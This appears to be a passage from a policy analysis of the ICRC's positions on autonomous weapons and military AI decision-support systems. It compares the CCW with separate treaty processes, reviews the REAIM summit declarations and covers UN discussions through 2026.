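
In October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the CCW's Third Review Conference adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces the text. Four of the six were among the seven states behind the 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons. The conference did not agree to the mandate, and on its last day Norway announced that it would invite willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They first met in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted the Convention on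 Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

The CCW's parties kept working on cluster munitions in the meantime. In June 2007 the United States, which had opposed negotiations, said it would support them within the CCW, and in November the parties agreed to negotiate a proposal. Switzerland told them it had hoped for a more ambitious mandate, according to the United Nations (2007) record of the meeting. The rival process in Oslo had probably helped to persuade the United States to support negotiations, but only on a weaker alternative. The CCW talks collapsed in 2011 over a draft protocol that would have let states keep many of their cluster munitions. The ICRC was among the draft's critics because the protocol would have protected civilians less than the 2008 convention does.

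The two treaties have had some effect on countries that never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016. Yet in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine. According to a 2026 working paper for that year's review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, states are joining more slowly, one has withdrawn, and the weapons are still being used, transferred and produced. Reuters reported in August 2026 that European countries had recently left the landmine treaty over threats from Russia. States can also withdraw from the CCW and its protocols, so choosing that forum would not prevent withdrawals.

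### Leaving the CCW or staying

The argument for leaving the CCW is mainly about time. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a 2021 comment on the ICRC's new position, the British weapons-law organisation Article 36 wrote that the CCW had to move directly to negotiations or states should begin them "independently". After the 2026 conference, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Anna Hehir, the institute's specialist in military AI, told NPR that the weapons were likely to spread in the meantime, since individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or even build some of them. If she is right, an instrument that arrives in 2028 and may not be binding could come too late to prevent that spread.

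States that left could negotiate among themselves, as they did on cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference. Such a conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The main reason for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries best able to build autonomous weapons. It might leave out China too. In 2023 China said it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states shared a definition and "conditions are ripe", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The offer is heavily qualified, but China made it in the CCW. Many of the states that want a treaty also want to negotiate it there. The 44 behind the 2025 working paper, including France and Germany, asked for negotiations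 "within the CCW". If such countries stayed away from a separate process, the resulting treaty would bind few major arms producers.

However, negotiating in the CCW guarantees less than this argument suggests. A government can allow a protocol to be adopted and then join it years later or not at all. The United States helped write the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers but became a party only in 2009. Because the CCW works by consensus, governments that plan to stay out of a protocol can also weaken it for everyone else.

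It is also uncertain how much stigma a treaty would attach to autonomous weapons. Landmines and cluster bomblets leave debris and injuries that investigators can identify, which helps campaigners shame governments that reject the treaties banning them. But autonomy may be only a software setting, and a drone strike can look the same whether or not a person chose the target. The ICRC told the GGE in 2024 that companies' claims about autonomous strikes were "extremely difficult to verify". A treaty without the main military powers would therefore probably influence them less than those earlier treaties did.

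This makes moving the talks out of the CCW now look premature, but it is not a good reason to rule out moving them later. States could spend the two years in Geneva while preparing a General Assembly resolution that would convene negotiations if the CCW had produced nothing binding by 2028. Governments now lose very little by blocking a protocol. If negotiations could move elsewhere, those governments would risk other states writing the rules without them. That risk seems to have influenced the United States in 2007.

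In the statements described here, the ICRC has neither endorsed nor ruled out a treaty process outside the CCW. Spoljaric's reference to "other settings" left room for one. The joint appeal of August 2026 did too, since the "clearest path available" need not be the only one.

The ICRC has not explained this reticence, but there are plausible reasons for it. As a neutral organisation, it has to work with the armed forces of states on both sides of the argument. Backing another forum before November 2026 would also have weakened its appeal to the Review Conference. If it had promised to stay in the CCW, opponents would have known that they could block negotiations without consequence.

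The ICRC's record suggests it cares more about the content of a ban than about the forum. It called for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1994, before anyone had proposed negotiating one outside the CCW, and it supported Canada's process after the CCW agreed only to restrictions. In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC cites the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that treaties can work, although states negotiated both outside the CCW. If a group of governments began a similar process for autonomous weapons, the ICRC would probably take part, as it did in Oslo in 1997 and in Dublin in 2008.

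## REAIM and military AI beyond autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, which are among the most widespread military uses of AI. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, the ICRC asks states to apply existing IHL to these systems and add safeguards, but does not call for a separate treaty.

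### How a recommendation reaches a commander

Decision-support systems combine data such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals, and turn them into analyses, predictions or recommendations. An army may use several of them for one attack. Suppose one program links phone signals to a building and proposes it as an enemy command post. Another suggests a munition, and a third estimates how many civilians the strike would kill. The commander sees these results and decides whether to attack. If the first program has mistaken an apartment block for the command post next door, the other two will do their calculations for the wrong building. The ICRC warns that errors can build up in this way across the planning process.

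Software may inform a commander's judgement of whether a strike would be lawful, but it cannot replace that judgement. In practice, the commander may have little time to judge. Armies want these systems largely because they speed up planning, but faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

The commander may also be unable to see why the program chose this building, especially if it uses machine learning. The program's data may be poor, because wars are chaotic and enemies deceive each other. Even good training data can lose their value once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

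People also tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. This tendency, called automation bias, is stronger under stress. The ICRC is concerned that someone might launch an attack based on the output alone and become a "human rubber stamp". The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is partly about this. In 2024 an intelligence officer told the Israeli magazine +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each target, while the army said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, human approval can't have added much protection.

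The ICRC does not oppose decision-support tools as such. It thinks they could gather information about where civilians are, help a commander choose a less destructive weapon, or alert troops to a protected emblem such as the red cross. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and their commanders treat the estimates as one source among several when they assess proportionality.

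### The safeguards

The submission ends with 16 "preliminary" recommendations for developers and armed forces. Developers should show users how an output follows from the data, how current the data are and how much weight each dataset carries, without overwhelming them. They should test the system against enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, and retest it whenever its function or intended use changes. Armed forces should first ask whether they need such a tool. If they do, they should train its users to recognise automation bias, and use it only for tasks and settings in which developers have rigorously tested it.

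In the example of the command post, the commander would have to check the proposal against all other reasonably available intelligence. The army should also slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation, a practice the ICRC calls "tactical patience". It would then lose some of the speed for which it bought the software. Afterwards, the army should review how the system and its users performed, and suspend the system if it proved unreliable.

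The ICRC holds that decision-support systems must never form part of nuclear command and control, and that they must not generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into autonomous weapons that attack people. Without the second rule, a government could present the software that picks out people as mere decision support, and the weapon as only carrying out its recommendations.

Some of the safeguards concern detention. Armies may use AI to help decide whom to detain and for how long, or to manage detention facilities. The ICRC, whose delegates visit detainees, wants the authorities to keep direct contact with the people they hold, partly because guards who rely on software may miss problems they would notice in person.

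### Existing law with additions

In its *Statement to the First Committee* (2025), the ICRC asked states to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and, for military AI more broadly, to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's life, liberty or dignity at risk. In its April submission, it allows for "additional legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures" where necessary, and says that their form may depend on how the AI is used. For cyber operations, where AI could find and exploit software flaws by itself, the ICRC asks states to consider whether existing law protects civilians enough.

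Existing law requires some of the safeguards. States must include a decision-support system in their legal reviews if it is part of a weapon or of the process for using one. The ICRC would like them to review every system that informs decisions to use force or detain people, at least as a matter of good practice.

There are sensible reasons to treat decision support differently from autonomous weapons. A person still decides on each attack, and the existing rules bind that person. The software also ranges from supply planning to targeting, so a general ban would cover many harmless tools.

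Outsiders can hardly check whether armies follow this approach. To find out whether a commander really weighed a recommendation, investigators would need computer logs and testimony, which armies tend to keep secret. None of the 16 recommendations asks armies to publish their reviews or admit outside inspectors. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons could make the problem worse, because an army could get around the ban by having an officer approve a strike every few seconds. Some campaigners therefore want to go further. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches signed a statement calling for a halt to AI in the whole process of finding and attacking targets, including decision support.

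### The three summits

The three REAIM summits, whose scope includes decision support, have each produced a voluntary text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No | No |

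About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the first summit, which the Netherlands organised with South Korea. The figure of 57 states comes from *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written a month later by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Some later press reports omitted China from the states that endorsed in 2023, but GCSP counted every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia among them. The programme also included a session on whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL, in which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, took part.

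China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its Blueprint. The Blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is close to one of the ICRC's two exclusions, but the ICRC would keep decision-support systems out of nuclear command and control completely.

Support fell sharply at A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By late February 40 had signed, and a later list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names. India and Israel are also missing from it. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. The declaration's 20 principles were not demanding. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share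 information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body the Netherlands launched at the first summit, made more ambitious proposals in its final report in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, found only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the A Coruña text. States left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. The summit also closed without any sign of whether there would be a fourth.

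### The ICRC's part in REAIM

There is little public record of what the ICRC did at the three REAIM summits. It welcomed the first one, but its April 2025 submission does not mention REAIM, and neither does the passage on military AI in its *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), written for the First Committee that October. In that passage, the ICRC urged states to hold "structured discussions" on military AI in the General Assembly and "other relevant fora".

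The ICRC's role in REAIM is much harder to trace than its role in the CCW, because it has published no record of work on the REAIM texts comparable to its detailed proposals and comments in the CCW. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a more defined role for itself as an adviser to successive host governments.

The ICRC is reticent about REAIM even though it supports other voluntary texts. In the same October 2025 paper, it called on all states to endorse a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which 88 had already joined. It has also complained that their use there still causes enormous civilian harm, and said that states must turn their commitments into action. It therefore seems to value voluntary texts for how they change what armies do. By that standard, the REAIM texts are still unproven because they consist mostly of general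 principles.

The ICRC has said since 2022 that voluntary measures alone will not be enough for autonomous weapons. Its April 2025 submission supports a binding instrument, which states could adopt "in whichever forum they choose", and asks them to include binding rules on autonomous weapons in wider discussions of military AI. REAIM could help with that as a complement to treaty talks, but the ICRC has not indicated that it would accept a summit declaration as a substitute.

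### Companies and academics in the room

The case for an open forum is that governments do not build most of this technology by themselves. Engineers may learn of a system's faults long before diplomats do, and academics can test claims that manufacturers do not want to question. In its closing remarks at Seoul, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) credited the Blueprint to the "combined wisdom" of governments, academia, industry and civil society. The ICRC's recommendations partly support this argument, since many of them are for developers.

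Critics worry about what companies gain in return. WILPF (2025), the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, listed war profiteering among its concerns in its own submission to the Secretary-General. A company that sells targeting software benefits from rules that cover how to use it well but not whether to use it. The phrase "responsible AI" already emphasizes how, whereas the ICRC wants armed forces to consider first whether a system is suitable at all. However, governments left the commission's binding nuclear proposal out of the A Coruña text, so that omission is a poor example of industry influence. RSIS attributes it to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on their arsenals.

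Another fear is that voluntary texts reduce the pressure for a treaty, though this does not seem to have happened among states that support one. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the A Coruña text, and in November 2026 they were among the seven states that proposed negotiations on binding rules. The fear is more plausible for the treaty's opponents, who can cite a declaration as proof that they are acting. The United States endorsed the first two summit texts without accepting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But by 2026 it would not sign the voluntary text either, so REAIM alone can hardly explain the absence of a treaty.

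The ICRC also reaches companies outside the summits. In June 2025 it ran a stand among defence contractors at an AI conference in Washington, where its legal adviser Jonathan Horowitz talked about the harm technology can cause on the battlefield (Combs, 2025, *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder*). In its talks with technology firms, the ICRC explains IHL and how to design systems that reduce civilian harm. It also appeals to their self-interest by pointing out that a company's infrastructure can become a lawful target if an army uses it for military action.

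### Military AI at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution they had sponsored, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC made its submission in response. A further resolution in December 2025 set up three days of informal exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), they were the first meeting of their kind under UN auspices, and non-governmental organisations took part as well as states. UNODA (2026) sent the ICRC a note about the meeting.

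This process suits the ICRC's request for structured discussions better than REAIM does, because it is open to every UN member, including the powers that have stayed out of the summit texts. Its output so far is modest, as the resolution asked only for a factual summary for the First Committee, with no negotiated text. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could grow into a single, more permanent forum, but they expect difficulty because several initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. A single forum would also carry a risk for the treaty on autonomous weapons, because governments that oppose the treaty could ask to settle the much larger subject of military AI first.

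The ICRC has also taken both subjects to the Security Council. In September 2025 its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, told a debate on AI that the ICRC judges new weapons by their actual results, "the good, the bad, and the unconscionable", rather than by their developers' hopes. On 24 November 2026, in a debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, Spoljaric called for human control over every "weapon, technology or method of war". That wording is broad enough to include decision support, since the ICRC counts software that influences how armies use their weapons as part of the method of warfare.
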